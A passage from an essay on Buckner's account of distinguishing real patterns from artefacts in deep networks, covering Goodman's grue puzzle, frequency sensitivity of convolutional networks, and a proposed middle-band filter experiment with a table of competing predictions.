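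Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions equally, yet everyone expects emeralds to be green after it too. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of which similarities to rely on. That is a practical reason to trust human categories, but it doesn't show that other categories would fail. The same puzzle arises for a network trained on photographs in which a muzzle and a hidden pattern both predict "dog", but the network has no evolved sense of which similarities to rely on.

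Buckner thinks that to tell real patterns from artefacts, researchers need a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce, and he suggests three ways to build one.

Some frequency effects can be traced to a network's design. Image generators used to leave faint checkerboards in their pictures, until researchers found that the spacing of one operation caused them and changed it. Tsuzuku and Sato tested networks with single waves and found that convolutional networks were sensitive to certain frequencies, while fully connected networks mostly were not. That kind of sensitivity seems to be at least partly an artefact of convolution.

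Another test is to compare different networks, since a pattern that very different networks all learn is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The evidence from this test is mixed for non-robust features, which carry over between network designs but much less well between learning methods.

Scientists can also test a pattern by changing it. If this lets them control the thing they are studying, the pattern is probably more than an artefact. This test works better for Buckner's main example, predicting how proteins fold, than for photographs, because editing a photograph's pixels doesn't change the dog it shows. For photographs, scientists could instead change the scene or the camera and check whether the pattern disappears. It came from the fur if clipping the dog's coat removes it, and from the camera if using a different camera does.

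Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so they are part of the picture there. A trace left by one kind of camera would be a nuisance to someone sorting pictures of animals, but it would be what a forensic investigator wanted.

### What a new filter would show

These views make different predictions about a filter that no one has used in training. A good test filter would remove a middle band, say 5 to 9 cycles per image on CIFAR-10, with gradual edges to reduce ripples. People would first name the objects in the filtered images. Training another network on these images would show how much information they still contain.

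| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network lacks the concept | People cope, but networks fail on each new filter, however many others they trained on | Failures fade as training covers more filters |
| Other cues outweigh the concept | Retraining only the last layer, on other filters, prevents most of the errors | Errors persist until the earlier layers change too |
| People's eyes protect them | People also fail when the filter removes detail they see well | People cope at every picture size |
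| The removed detail is real evidence | A network trained on that band alone also works on photographs from other cameras and collections | It works only on the original collection |
| The removed detail is an artefact | Failures depend on the network's design or learning method | Very different networks fail on the same images |

Several of these views could be true together. For example, the way the eye works might explain why people tolerate a fine filter, while the band that the filter removes contains real evidence about the object.

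The first two conflict about what a network has learned, and they are also the easiest to test. Testing the first requires only Jo and Bengio's combined network and a filter outside its training set. For the second, researchers could take the network trained on ordinary photographs, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer on ordinary, low-pass and randomly filtered images. If the network then recognised objects in middle-band filtered images about as well as people do, the earlier layers must already have contained most of what it needed to recognise them.
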